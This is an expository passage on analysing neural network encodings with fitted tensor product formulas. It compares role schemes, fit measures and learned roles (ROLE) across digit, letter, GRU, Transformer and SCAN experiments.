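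Suppose the network encodes letters by their distance from the end. A left-to-right formula has one vector for M in second place, but the network has five, because the second letter is last in a two-letter list, second-to-last in a three-letter list, and so on up to fifth-to-last in a six-letter list. Minimizing the squared error makes the formula's vector a blend of the five, weighted towards the most common list lengths. The decoder was never trained on such blends and often decodes them incorrectly.

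Left-to-right roles fail here even though they fully preserve the order of the letters, which is all anyone needs to write the list backwards. The left-to-right and right-to-left schemes also have the same number of roles, so the fitting adjusts the same number of parameters in each. The gap between 98.6% and 6.2% therefore comes from how the network arranges the information, which the method is meant to detect, and not from missing information or a smaller formula.

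Bag-of-words roles fail because they produce a plain sum, which gives Q M Z and Z M Q the same vector. Only lists with one possible order, such as a single letter or several copies of the same letter, avoid this problem.

Bidirectional roles score slightly higher than right-to-left roles, but this difference is harder to interpret. A bidirectional role contains the distance from the end as its second number. If the fitting gives the same vector to (0, 2), (1, 2), (2, 2) and (3, 2), which all mean "third-to-last", and does the same for every other distance, the bidirectional scheme becomes the right-to-left scheme. It can therefore always match right-to-left roles, and its near-perfect score does not show that the network keeps track of distance from the beginning. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that the fitted formula may contain distinctions the network does not make. Finding the superfluous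 ones would require removing distinctions until the accuracy fell. They did not do this because they cared more about whether any tensor product formula fits than about which one does.

They also chose to supply the roles themselves, although an analysis can learn them. A poor score for a hand-picked scheme is evidence against that scheme only, because the network may use roles that nobody has tried.

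### How the encoder gets there

The fitted formula receives the whole list Q M Z C at once, so it can assign Q the role "fourth-to-last" directly. The GRU's encoder reads one letter at a time, and when it reads Q it has no information about how many letters will follow. After Q M Z, the last letter is Z, but after the encoder reads C, Z becomes second-to-last, M third-to-last and Q fourth-to-last. An encoder that ends up with right-to-left roles must in effect give every stored letter a new role each time it reads another letter.

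A matrix that turns each role vector into the next one would move all the stored letters along by one role in a single step. The encoder would then only have to add the new letter as "last". A good fit to the GRU's final vectors cannot show whether it does anything of this kind, because many different sequences of updates could lead to the same 64 numbers.

McCoy and colleagues compare their work to a biologist's description of the structure of a complete feather without studying how feathers grow. The usual architectures do not contain the tensor product as an operation, so the network presumably builds its vectors in some other way. The substitution test also does not show how the decoder extracts the letters. The decoder may perform something like unbinding or use some other computation that works on vectors with this structure.

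## What counts as a good approximation

A fitted formula never reproduces a network's vectors exactly, so researchers have to decide how much error to accept. They use three measures, which can give conflicting results for the same fit.

### Distance, explained variance and right answers

The fitting procedure minimizes the mean squared error, but this error means little by itself because it depends on the scale of the numbers. Suppose one number in a network's vector is 1, 3, 5 and 7 on four inputs, and the formula gives 2, 3, 5 and 6. The mean squared error is 0.5. If all these numbers were ten times as large, the error would be 50, although the fit would be just as good.

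R², also known as the variance explained, does not depend on scale. It compares the formula's error with the error of always guessing the network's average vector:

R² = 1 − (error of the formula) / (error of the average)

In the example the average is 4, and guessing 4 every time gives an error of 5, so R² is 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.9. A perfect fit has an R² of 1, and a formula that does no better than the average has an R² of 0.

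Zhang and McCoy report both measures for three models that turn English sentences into vectors:

| Model | R² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.940 | 0.0000427 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.916 | 0.0000157 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.900 | 0.0000095 |

ModernBERT has the best fit by R² but the worst by mean squared error, because its activations vary more from sentence to sentence. Mean squared error is useful for comparing two formulas fitted to the same network, but not for comparing networks.

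Substitution accuracy counts right answers and ignores distance. Its strictness depends on whether an answer is a single number or a whole list, and Zhang and McCoy score both. For single numbers, they give the decoder the correct earlier outputs, so one mistake cannot cause another. For whole lists, the decoder has to continue from its own outputs, and one wrong number makes the whole list wrong. If a decoder got each number right 90% of the time, independently, it would get only 53% of six-number lists right.

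### Right answers from an imperfect fit

Zhang and McCoy fitted the formula to six small recurrent networks, which copied or reversed lists of six numbers. Two were plain recurrent networks, two were GRUs, and two were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which have gates and a second stored vector. All six networks made no mistakes on the 5,000 test lists when they used their own encodings. With the formula's vectors in their place, the results were:

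| Network | Task | R² | Lists right out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Copying | 0.985 | 5,000 |
| LSTM | Copying | 0.975 | 5,000 |
| GRU | Copying | 0.934 | 4,995 |
| Plain | Reversal | 0.833 | 5,000 |
| LSTM | Reversal | 0.972 | 4,999 |
| GRU | Reversal | 0.931 | 4,998 |

The mean R² is 0.9385 and the mean substitution accuracy is 99.97%. The formula therefore leaves about 6% of the variance unexplained on average, but the decoder loses almost no right answers. The most extreme case is the plain network that reverses lists, where the formula leaves about 17% of the variance unexplained and the decoder still makes no mistakes. The GRU that copies has a much higher R², but its decoder makes the most mistakes.

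This is possible because a decoder chooses the number with the highest score at each step, so an error in the vector matters only if it changes which score is highest. The missing 17% may lie in directions that barely affect the scores, or the errors may be too small to change the decoder's choice. The published figures do not show which. One way to find out would be to add random errors of the same size to the network's own vectors. If the decoder still made no mistakes, perfect substitution accuracy would be easier to achieve than it appears.

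McCoy and colleagues (2026) write that a successful fit captures all the information present in the target network. The results from the six recurrent networks support a narrower claim, that the fit captures what the decoder needs to produce its answers. The rest of the vector could follow a different formula or no formula at all.

### Small errors that change the answer

An approximation can also be very close to the network's vectors and still cause the decoder to make many errors. Suppose a network encodes two-letter lists in two numbers, and both orders of each pair of letters are equally common. The first number is 10 or −10, depending on which two letters the list contains, and the second is 0.1 or −0.1, depending on their order. A bag-of-words formula can match the first number exactly, but its best guess for the second is always 0 because it ignores order. Pooled over both numbers,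 R² is 0.9999, yet the decoder gets half the lists wrong when given the approximated vectors.

In LLMs, a few numbers in each vector can dominate in this way. McCoy and colleagues therefore put the numbers in a vector on a common scale before training a separate network to reconstruct sentences from an LLM's vectors.

A milder case comes from the 2018 paper, in which McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to SPINN, a recurrent network that builds sentence vectors along a tree. They measured how often a classifier gave the same answer for the formula's vectors as for the originals. The classifier had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The errors in this table are fractions of the error that remained when they fitted the formula to random vectors:

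| Role scheme | Error | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 0.25 | 58% |
| Left-to-right | 0.22 | 72% |
| Tree positions | 0.18 | 76% |

Replacing bag-of-words with left-to-right roles reduces the error by 0.03 and raises agreement by 14 points. Replacing left-to-right roles with tree positions reduces the error by slightly more but raises agreement by only 4 points. How much a reduction in error matters depends on which part of the vector is approximated better.

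### Could the formula fit anything?

The formula has far less freedom to fit arbitrary vectors than its number of adjustable values suggests. In Zhang and McCoy's experiments, the matrix W alone has over a million. But the 120 filler-role pairs and the constant contribute only one vector each, so at most 121 vectors of 256 numbers, or about 31,000 numbers, determine the encodings of all 64 million possible lists.

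The fitting procedure adjusts the formula only to bring its vectors closer to the network's, without using the decoder. When the decoder then gives the right answers from the formula's vectors, this is evidence of a good approximation, because the formula was not fitted to produce those answers. If researchers instead adjusted the formula until the decoder gave the right answers, they might find vectors that work in the decoder but are very different from the network's own.

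The best reply to the objection is that sensible role schemes fail. Left-to-right roles failed on the reversing network with as many parameters as right-to-left roles. In 2018 McCoy and colleagues also tried making the formula larger. Increasing the filler and role vectors from 20 numbers to 60 raised the parameter count from about 24,000 to 217,000, and every failing scheme did slightly worse:

| Role scheme | 24,000 parameters | 217,000 parameters |
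|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Wickelroles | 17.5% | 13.8% |
| Tree positions | 18.8% | 17.2% |
| Bag-of-words | 0.2% | 0.1% |

For left-to-right roles, this control is weaker than it looks. With ten digits and six positions, vectors of 20 numbers already let the formula assign any vector to each digit-position pair, so extra parameters add no flexibility. The result for Wickelroles is more informative because that scheme has over a hundred roles, and longer vectors do make it more flexible. The same paper also shows that the right scheme needs little capacity, since right-to-left roles reached 99.2% with number-by-number multiplication and only 4,600 parameters.

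The 2026 paper makes a similar comparison for letters. Wickelroles have 729 roles and bidirectional roles have 21, so approximating the GRUs takes 40,764 parameters with wickelroles and 26,604 with bidirectional roles. McCoy and colleagues tested four kinds of network on three tasks, and bidirectional roles did better than wickelroles in all twelve combinations.

Wickelroles give some different lists the same encoding. McCoy and colleagues doubt that this explains the low scores, because Wickelroles did fairly well on one of the twelve combinations. The ambiguity is also too rare to explain them, since it can arise only if the same two neighbouring letters occur twice in a list, which happens in about 1.5% of random six-letter lists. A more serious problem is that each of the 729 roles gets, on average, about a thirty-fifth as many training examples as each of the 21, so the extra parameters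 do not help much.

Another comparison avoids the ambiguity. McCoy and colleagues gave LLMs lists of nouns without repeats, so knowing which word precedes each word is enough to reconstruct the list. A scheme based on the preceding word did substantially worse than bidirectional roles, even though it had 301 roles and the bidirectional scheme had only 12.

For GPT-OSS, an LLM from OpenAI with publicly available weights, it is harder to dismiss parameter count as the reason one scheme fits better than another. The most successful scheme gives each word a role based on its place in the task, such as "adjective modifying the object". In five of six tasks, it also had more roles than the rival scheme based on linear position, for example 185 against 94 in arithmetic. McCoy and colleagues point out that the winning scheme had fewer roles in logic problems (1,772 against 1,956), and that in predicting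 the output of computer code, a simpler task-based scheme with 99 roles slightly outperformed the positional scheme with 1,329. In the three grammar tasks, however, the winning scheme had more roles and only a small lead, so the fit alone is weak evidence that GPT-OSS uses grammatical roles. For two of those tasks, McCoy and colleagues rely on causal edits instead.

For some networks, none of the role schemes that researchers have tried gives a good approximation. In 2018 McCoy and colleagues trained a network to copy lists of digits, using a decoder that worked through the list in both directions. The network got 94.9% of lists right with its own encodings, but only 40.0% with approximations built from the best of six role schemes. Either the network uses roles outside these six schemes or its encodings do not follow the formula.

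These replies assume that the roles are reasonably coarse. If a letter's role were its position together with the entire list, every list would have its own role vectors, and the formula could fit each encoding separately. Testing on new lists would reveal this, because the formula would have no trained vectors for their roles. But testing on new lists built from familiar filler-role pairs cannot show whether the network combines fillers and roles by a rule. McCoy and colleagues built a network with an unrelated random vector for each letter in each position, and the formula fitted that network well too. Only a test on withheld filler-role pairs distinguished it from a network with real tensor products.

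R. Thomas McCoy is an author of all three papers that report these controls, so the replies do not come from independent groups.

### Roles the network may not have

A richer role scheme can imitate a poorer one, as the bidirectional fit to the reversing network showed. If the richer scheme fits well, its roles are sufficient to describe what the decoder uses, but the network may not make all the distinctions that the scheme makes.

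McCoy and colleagues approximated a GRU that copies digits using bidirectional roles, which record each digit's distance from both ends of the list, and left-to-right roles, which record only its distance from the beginning. Substitution accuracy was 99.2% with bidirectional roles and 87.1% with left-to-right roles, so distance from the beginning is enough for most lists but not all. They also trained a GRU to interleave digits by alternating between the two ends of the list, so that 1 2 3 4 5 becomes 1 5 2 4 3. Bidirectional roles again reached 99.2%, but left-to-right roles reached only 26.9% and right-to-left roles 18.1%. This is good evidence that the interleaving network encodes something about both distances.

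Even so, it may not need all 21 bidirectional roles. The first digit of a list always comes out first, whatever the length, so one role could do the work of the six that the scheme has for first place. Finding the roles the network does need would require paring the scheme down:

1. Start with a scheme that fits well.
2. Merge two of its roles, fit the formula again and measure the accuracy on new lists.
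3. Keep the merger if the accuracy stays the same, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat until every further merger lowers the accuracy.

With 21 roles, there are 210 possible mergers in the first round alone. For comparison, in 2026 McCoy and colleagues fitted 600 formulas to test five role schemes on ten copies of each of twelve combinations of network and task. The result could also depend on the order of the mergers, so there might be more than one minimal scheme.

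Looking for roles with similar fitted vectors would be quicker but less reliable. Two role vectors can differ in a direction that W removes, so that difference doesn't appear in the network's coordinates. The comparison therefore has to use W's output vectors.

Merging roles as long as substitution accuracy doesn't drop finds the distinctions the decoder uses. Using R² instead also finds distinctions that are present in the vectors but that the decoder doesn't use. For example, if a network encodes distance from the beginning but its decoder doesn't use it, merging roles that differ only in that distance would lower R² and leave substitution accuracy unchanged.

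### Which decoder reads the vectors

The network's own decoder gives the most direct evidence about what the network uses, but only for the task it performs. For a GRU that sorted digits, McCoy and colleagues found that bag-of-words roles reached 89.2% accuracy and the other five schemes between 87.8% and 92.3%. They suggest that the network had learned to discard most of the order. That may be right, but a sorting decoder needs only the digits in the list, so it would work equally well if the encoding still contained their order. Comparing R² with and without ordered roles would give better evidence.

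Many models have no decoder that turns the vector back into a list or sentence, so researchers train a new classifier or decoder, called a reader, on the model's original vectors. They then freeze the reader and give it the formula's vectors. If the reader still works, the formula reproduces whatever the reader relies on, but the model itself may never use that information. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this limit for the readers they trained on LLMs.

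A simple classifier can also miss information that the network uses. Zhang and McCoy trained linear classifiers to read each number from the encodings of their six networks. For the GRU that reversed lists, the classifier identified the first number in only 58.7% of cases, although the network's own decoder always got it right. A researcher who relied only on the classifier would conclude that the encoding often lacked the number.

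If the task used to test a formula is too easy, almost any formula passes. In 2018 McCoy and colleagues had a classifier judge whether two sentences were paraphrases, using vectors from a network trained on film reviews. The classifier gave the same answer for the formula's vectors as for the originals in 98% to 99% of cases under every role scheme, including bag-of-words. But its scores on the original vectors were about what it would get by calling every pair a paraphrase, so it probably gave nearly the same answer whatever vectors it received.

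The test is even easier if the classifier is trained on the formula's vectors. For InferSent, another sentence model, a frozen classifier for the task with three possible answers was right 84% of the time on the original vectors and at most 72% on the formula's. When McCoy and colleagues trained new classifiers on the formula's vectors, accuracy dropped little for three of their four sentence models across the tasks they tried. That result shows that the formula's vectors contain useful information about the sentences, but not that they resemble the originals.

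Finally, a formula can match a network's accuracy without matching its outputs. If the network is right on 76% of inputs, the formula could be right on a different 76%. Measuring agreement, the share of inputs on which both give the same output, would reveal this. Accuracy and agreement also differ when the formula is more accurate than the original, as it sometimes was with readers trained on LLM vectors.

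### What a convincing claim needs

- Both R² and substitution accuracy on inputs left out of the fitting, next to the network's own accuracy.
- A much worse result for bag-of-words roles, and for at least one scheme that preserves order and has as many roles.
- Coarser versions of the successful scheme that fail, if the claim is that the network uses these particular roles.
- The network's own frozen decoder, if the claim is about what the network uses. A reader trained only on the original vectors can support a claim about what they contain.
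- A test on withheld filler-role pairs, if the claim is that the network combines fillers and roles by a rule.

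## Small networks trained on lists and trees

The first evidence for the formula came from networks trained to copy, reverse, interleave or sort short lists of digits. In 2018 McCoy and colleagues generated 50,000 different lists of one to six digits and trained on 40,000 of them. They paired three kinds of encoder with three kinds of decoder in all nine combinations and trained each pair five times on each of the four tasks, which produced 180 networks. They then tested six role schemes on each network, which took 1,080 fits.

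### Three ways to read and write a list

A left-to-right encoder is an ordinary recurrent network that reads one digit at a time. A two-way encoder, which the 2018 paper calls bidirectional, joins the final states of two such networks that start at opposite ends of the list. A tree encoder combines vectors from the bottom of a tree to the top. For 3, 1, 1, 6, whose tree is (3 ((1 1) 6)), it first computes a single vector for the two 1s, then combines this vector with the 6, and finally combines the result with the 3 to produce the encoding.

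The decoders mirror the encoders. A left-to-right decoder updates its state once for each digit it produces. A two-way decoder runs through the output from both ends and uses both states to choose each digit. A tree decoder turns the top vector into a left and a right vector, then repeats this with each new vector until it reaches the leaves, where it produces digits.

Every encoding has 60 numbers, so each half of a two-way encoder contributes only 30. The decoders receive a signal for when to stop, but not the digits they have already produced. For a tree decoder, the signal is a list of the positions that are leaves.

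McCoy and colleagues expected left-to-right networks to use left-to-right roles, bidirectional networks to use bidirectional roles, and tree networks to use tree positions. The table gives the results for copying. The third column is each network's accuracy with its own encodings, and the last three columns are substitution accuracies.

| Encoder | Decoder | Own accuracy | Left-to-right roles | Bidirectional roles | Tree roles |
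|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | Left-to-right | 99.9% | 87.1% | 99.2% | 24.6% |
| Two-way | Left-to-right | 99.3% | 74.8% | 92.1% | 20.7% |
| Tree | Left-to-right | 98.1% | 70.8% | 86.5% | 52.9% |
| Left-to-right | Two-way | 94.9% | 27.5% | 40.0% | 23.8% |
| Two-way | Two-way | 83.4% | 9.7% | 17.9% | 12.8% |
| Tree | Two-way | 89.1% | 35.9% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Left-to-right | Tree | 97.9% | 5.3% | 9.4% | 88.1% |
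| Two-way | Tree | 96.7% | 5.1% | 8.8% | 83.5% |
| Tree | Tree | 98.9% | 4.1% | 7.6% | 95.8% |

Of the three networks whose encoder and decoder match, only the tree network behaves as expected. The two-way network fits none of the schemes. The left-to-right network fits bidirectional roles best and left-to-right roles nearly as well, but right-to-left roles reach only 11.2%. McCoy and colleagues call this network's roles "mildly bidirectional" because distance from the beginning matters much more than distance from the end.

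Two observations on the companion page also suggest that the copying network uses bidirectional roles. McCoy and colleagues computed vectors by analogy from the encodings of other lists and passed them to the network's decoder. The decoder always produced the right list when the analogy held under bidirectional roles, less often when it held only under left-to-right roles, and least often when it held only under right-to-left roles. The network also fails on most one-digit lists, and they suggest that this is because a lone digit has its own bidirectional role, which hardly ever occurs in training. That is plausible, but only ten one-digit lists exist, and a decoder trained on so few of them might fail under any role scheme.

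### When tree roles win

The network with a tree encoder and a tree decoder is the clearest case of tree structure in these experiments. Tree roles reach 95.8%, and the next best scheme, Wickelroles, reaches 9.5%. In the left-to-right network, bidirectional roles reach 99.2% and tree roles 24.6%. Tree roles do far better in the first network and bidirectional roles in the second, so greater general flexibility can't explain the success of either scheme.

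Tree roles suit a tree decoder for much the same reason that right-to-left roles suit a network that reverses lists. To reach a digit at position RLL, the decoder always takes the right-hand vector at the first split and the left-hand vector at the next two. A digit's left-to-right position does not determine these steps, since the second digit is at RLL in 3, 1, 1, 6 but at LR in 1, 2, 3. A formula with left-to-right roles has only one vector for a 1 in second place, and that vector must represent the 1 at every tree position where it can occur.

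The result for the network with a left-to-right encoder and a tree decoder is more surprising. The encoder reads the digits in order and never receives a tree, yet tree roles reach 88.1% and no other scheme exceeds 10.5%. The fixed rule described earlier builds the tree from the digits' values alone, so the encoder could learn to work out where each digit belongs. Apparently it did, because the tree decoder needs vectors that encode each digit's place in the tree.

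The researchers invented the rule that builds the trees, and the decoder receives the positions of the leaves in both training and testing. The experiment therefore shows that a vector can come to encode tree positions when the task requires them. It does not show the much stronger claim that a network will learn the grammatical structure of sentences from text.

With a tree encoder and a tree decoder, tree roles also do less well on reversal (61.2%) and interleaving (60.6%), although the networks themselves get 96.2% and 93.4% of lists right. The roles come from the input's tree, and the output may need a different one. For example, the 1 is at LL in both 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2. If we reverse the lists and apply the same rule, the 1 is at RR in 3, 2, 1 but at R in 2, 3, 1, so its role in the input does not determine its role in the output. This can't be the whole explanation, because sorting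 also changes the tree, yet tree roles reach 97.8% on that task.

### What the encoder and the decoder contribute

In the table, the decoder determines which scheme does best, except in networks with two-way decoders, where no scheme does well. With a left-to-right decoder, bidirectional roles do best whatever the encoder, and with a tree decoder, tree roles do best by a wide margin. The encoder has a smaller effect. With a left-to-right decoder, for example, tree roles reach 52.9% with a tree encoder but less than 25% with either of the other encoders. McCoy and colleagues note that designers of new architectures often focus on the encoder, and suggest that anyone who wants a particular kind of representation may do better to start with the decoder.

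This result is plausible given how these networks learn. Training adjusts the encoder only through the decoder's mistakes, so the encoder can arrange the digits in any way the decoder can use. A decoder that repeats one operation, without receiving its own output as input, can easily use only a few arrangements.

But substitution accuracy is biased towards the decoder, because it detects only the structure the decoder uses. A tree encoder might leave a lot of tree structure in its vectors that a left-to-right decoder ignores. R² would help to settle this, but McCoy and colleagues report only substitution accuracies for the digit networks.

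The main failure is with two-way decoders. For copying, the best result with these decoders is 56.9%, from Wickelroles with a tree encoder. Besides untried roles or a code that does not fit the formula, McCoy and colleagues suggest that these networks may never have found a reliable way to encode order. That would fit the low accuracy of the network with a two-way encoder and decoder, where 30 numbers per direction may be too few, but it fits less well with the network that has a left-to-right encoder, which copies 94.9% of lists correctly.

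The task also affects how well each type of role performs. With the same left-to-right encoder and two-way decoder, bidirectional roles reach 72.8% for interleaving, compared with 40.0% for copying. Interleaving draws on both ends of the list, so an item's distance from each end is useful. When the encoder and decoder both run left to right, the task can reverse which direction works better, as right-to-left roles rise from 11.2% for copying to 98.6% for reversal.

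### Letters and four architectures

All the digit networks were recurrent, and their decoders, unusually, did not receive their own output as input. The 2026 experiments removed both restrictions. McCoy and colleagues trained multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), GRUs, Transformers and bottleneck Transformers to copy, reverse and interleave lists of up to six letters. The decoders received the letters they had already produced, except in the MLP, which produced all its letters at once. Every network had to mark the end of its output itself. Each of the twelve combinations of architecture and task used 50,000 training lists and was rerun ten times.

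All the networks learned their tasks almost perfectly, and bidirectional roles fitted all of them well. The average substitution accuracy was above 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations and 97.3% for the bottleneck Transformer that reverses lists. Wickelroles also did fairly well on that Transformer, so the network may encode something about neighbouring letters that bidirectional roles miss.

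How well the other role schemes worked mostly depended on the task, as it had with digits, though bag-of-words roles failed in every case. Left-to-right roles generally worked better than right-to-left roles for copying and worse for reversal, and neither was adequate for most of the interleaving networks.

Some of the four architectures provide stronger evidence than others. The MLP has six input slots, one per position, and fills unused slots with a blank. Its first layers only compute weighted sums of the slots' contents. If we count the blank as another filler, the resulting vector is exactly a linearly transformed TPR with left-to-right roles, even without training. McCoy and colleagues fitted the vector one step later, after the network had replaced all negative numbers with zero. Only that step could have made the fit worse, so success with the MLP is not very surprising.

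The standard Transformer is a weak test for a different reason. The analysis treats each of its vectors as a single filler-role pair, so a good fit shows that a letter's vector depends on little besides the letter and its position. It doesn't show whether the network adds several pairs together in one vector, which is half of the claim being tested.

The bottleneck Transformer fills this gap because its decoder can use only the vector at the first position. The encoder's attention works in both directions, so this vector can include information from every letter. It must encode up to six letters and their order in 64 numbers, the same size as the GRU's encoding. It has no slots reserved for particular positions, and the architecture does not force the network to store the letters as a sum. The GRU and the bottleneck Transformer therefore provide the best evidence in this set of experiments.

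Zhang and McCoy's six networks extend the result to plain recurrent networks and LSTMs. The 2026 letter experiments have no two-way decoders, so they don't explain the worst failure from 2018. This omission matters when interpreting McCoy and colleagues' claim that the formula fits "across all tasks and architectures that we consider".

### Tasks that do not need order

Bag-of-words roles did well on the left-to-right network that sorts digits because sorting does not require a network to encode where the elements were. They scored 99.8% on the sorting network with a tree encoder and a left-to-right decoder, but under 1% on all nine copying networks.

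In 2026 McCoy and colleagues trained their four architectures to put letters in alphabetical order. They also tried a new role scheme, in which a letter's role is its place in the sorted list. In Q M Z C, for example, C is first and Q is third. Bag-of-words roles now fitted all four architectures at least reasonably well, but another scheme did better in each case:

| Network | Own accuracy | Best role scheme | Substitution accuracy |
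|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 97.3% | Alphabetical | 97.9% |
| GRU | Over 99% | Wickelroles | 93.5% |
| Transformer | Over 99% | Alphabetical | 87.1% |
| Bottleneck Transformer | Over 99% | Wickelroles | 97.9% |

For the MLP, the formula's vectors do as well as the network's own, though the MLP needed encodings of 128 numbers to learn this task, twice as many as for the others. For the GRU and the Transformer, the formula's vectors do clearly worse. McCoy and colleagues suggest that these two networks may follow the formula only roughly, or that their roles may combine several kinds of information, such as a letter's position, its neighbours and its alphabetical rank. Another possible explanation for the Transformer's low score, so far untested, is that each letter's vector also holds information about the other letters, because a letter's rank depends on what else is in the list.

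For most of the architectures, bidirectional roles also beat bag-of-words roles. The vectors therefore keep some information about the original order, and it affects the decoder even though the task doesn't use it. A GRU might easily keep such information, because it reads the letters one after another and later letters can partly overwrite earlier ones.

McCoy and colleagues concluded in 2018 that recurrent networks learn compositional representations only when the task requires them. The sorting results support this for the networks they discuss, but the sorting networks with tree decoders, which appear in their full results, are an exception. Bag-of-words roles fit these networks at no more than 27.5%, while tree roles fit at 81.6% to 97.8%. Sorting doesn't depend on input order whatever the decoder, so the task alone cannot explain the structure in these vectors. The tree decoder must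 require it, perhaps because it has to place the sorted digits at particular leaves.

### Size and feedback

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), who had no part in developing the method, found that network size also matters. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, they trained GRUs of six sizes to copy lists of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. All the networks copied at least 95% of lists correctly. The researchers then tried to change chosen tokens in a list by editing its encoding, and counted an edit as successful only if the whole output list was correct.

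Their first kind of edit assumes that each position has its own set of directions in the vector space, so changing the vector along those directions replaces only the token at that position. The second makes the same assumption about pairs of neighbouring tokens. The third assumes that all positions share the same directions but differ in scale, much as the digits of 462 count for hundreds, tens and ones. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the decoder could peel off one layer at a time.

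| Numbers in the encoding | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Separate directions for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Different scale for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The two largest networks represent the positions separately, while the two smallest seem to use only the onion representation. Csordás and colleagues present the onion representation as a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode everything as directions.

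This arrangement is less of a counterexample to the tensor product, because multiplying a filler by a role vector with just one number makes the filler vector longer or shorter, which is what the third edit assumes. Unbinding fails in that case, since several one-number role vectors can never be linearly independent. No linear operation can isolate a single token, although a nonlinear decoder still can. A formula with longer role vectors can imitate this arrangement, so a high substitution accuracy cannot rule it out. The 64-number GRUs of 2026 might store their letters either way, or in a mixture of the two.

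The small networks do not always use the onion. Csordás and colleagues also trained a control network of at most 64 numbers whose decoder did not receive its own output as feedback. Edits based on separate directions worked on this network. The decoders in McCoy and colleagues' 2018 digit networks also lacked this feedback, while those in their 2026 letter GRUs had it. Two networks of similar size that copy lists equally well may therefore arrange them differently depending on whether the decoder receives its own output.

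## Learning the roles instead of guessing them

When several role schemes fail to fit a network's vectors, a researcher can't tell whether the vectors lack the structure or the schemes used the wrong roles. This is true of the 2018 copying networks with two-way decoders, which none of the six schemes fits. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2020) replaced the hand-written scheme with a learned one. Their method, ROLE (for "Role Learner"), needs only the inputs and the target network's encodings.

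### How ROLE assigns a role

Ordinary DISCOVER takes each filler's role from a rule that the researcher wrote. ROLE computes the role instead:

1. An LSTM reads the filler vectors of the input. In the main experiment it reads in both directions, so a word's role can depend on what comes before and after it.
2. At each word, a further layer converts the LSTM's state into one weight for each of 50 available roles. The weights are positive and add up to 1.
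3. ROLE multiplies each of its 50 learned role vectors by its weight and adds the results. The word's role vector is this mixture.
4. ROLE puts these role vectors into the same linearly transformed TPR as ordinary DISCOVER.
5. Training adjusts the LSTM, the filler and role vectors and the transformation together, to bring the result closer to the target network's encoding.

A symbolic structure has distinct positions, so each word should have one role rather than 60% of one and 40% of another. Soulos and colleagues therefore add three penalties to the error. If a is the weight of one role for one word, the first penalty sums a(1 − a) over all roles and words, and the second sums −a². For a word with two possible roles, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give penalties of 0.5 and −0.5, while weights of 1 and 0 give 0 and −1. The weights for each word add up to 1, so the two penalties always differ by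 exactly 1 per word. Using both therefore has the same effect as doubling one, and the benefit that Soulos and colleagues saw from combining them probably comes from the stronger penalty.

The third penalty discourages two words from sharing a role. For each role, the penalty is (s(1 − s))², where s is the sum of that role's weights over the whole input. It is 0 if one word or no word has the role, and 4 if two words have it fully. If six words all shared one role, as in a bag of words, it would be 900.

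These penalties act only on ROLE. The target network has finished its training by then, so they cannot put discrete structure into its encodings.

Soulos and colleagues first tested ROLE on two encoders of digit lists that they had built as tensor products, so they knew the true roles. For the encoder with left-to-right roles, ROLE reached a substitution accuracy of 100% and recovered the roles perfectly. For the encoder with tree positions as roles, it reached 98.61%, practically the same as the encoder's own 98.62%, but its grouping of digits into roles matched the true one less well, with an agreement of 0.815 on a scale where 1 is perfect. ROLE can thus reproduce a network's behaviour almost completely with roles that are partly wrong.

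### Commands and actions

The main test uses SCAN, a task that Lake and Baroni designed in 2018 to study whether networks handle new combinations of familiar parts. The input is a command in a small artificial language, and the output is a sequence of actions:

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump twice | JUMP JUMP |
| jump left | TURN-LEFT JUMP |
| jump opposite left | TURN-LEFT TURN-LEFT JUMP |
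| jump around left | TURN-LEFT JUMP, four times over |
| jump after walk twice | WALK WALK JUMP |

The language has 13 words and 20,910 possible commands, which average 7.25 words. Strict rules determine every output, which depends on both the order and the grouping of the words. In the last example, "twice" applies to "walk" and not to "jump".

Soulos and colleagues trained a GRU that had to pass each command from encoder to decoder in a single vector of 100 numbers. On SCAN's simple split into training and test commands, it produced the whole action sequence correctly for 98.47% of the test commands. (Other splits, which withhold particular combinations, are much harder for such networks.) They then fitted ROLE and six hand-written schemes to its encodings. The substitution accuracies are averages over three runs:

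| Roles | Substitution accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned, soft mixtures | 94.83% |
| Learned, refitted with discrete roles | 92.44% |
| Learned, rounded after training | 81.71% |
| Wickelroles | 44.00% |
| Bidirectional | 10.72% |
| Right-to-left | 6.96% |
| Left-to-right | 6.68% |
| Bag-of-words | 4.52% |
| Tree positions | 4.31% |

The first row uses ROLE as trained. For the third, Soulos and colleagues gave each word only its highest-weighted role, without any further fitting. ROLE had not been trained with pure roles, so a drop in accuracy was likely, and its size varied a lot between runs. For the second row, they used the same rounded roles as labels and fitted an ordinary DISCOVER model to them from scratch. Accuracy recovered to within three points of the soft version, so mixing roles adds little beyond what discrete roles can provide.

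All six hand-written schemes fail on this network, even bidirectional roles, which fitted nearly all the letter networks. Someone who had tried only these schemes could easily have concluded that the network does not use tensor products. SCAN commands have up to nine words, which gives the bidirectional scheme 45 roles. ROLE used only 16 of its 50, so a larger number of roles doesn't explain its advantage.

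The bidirectional scheme fails because it ignores how a command divides into parts. The word "left" ends the first part of "jump opposite left after walk twice", but "thrice" ends the first part of "jump opposite left thrice after walk". Both commands have six words and "left" is third in each, so the bidirectional scheme must use the same vector for it in both, while ROLE assigns it two different roles.

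### What the learned roles mean

ROLE's roles are only numbered vectors. To find out what they stand for, Soulos and colleagues studied which words received which roles in the training commands and wrote 47 rules to predict them. The rules correctly predict every word's role in 98.7% of commands, and they do as well on test commands as on the training commands they were derived from. This figure measures how well the rules describe ROLE, while the evidence for how well ROLE describes the GRU is the substitution accuracy.

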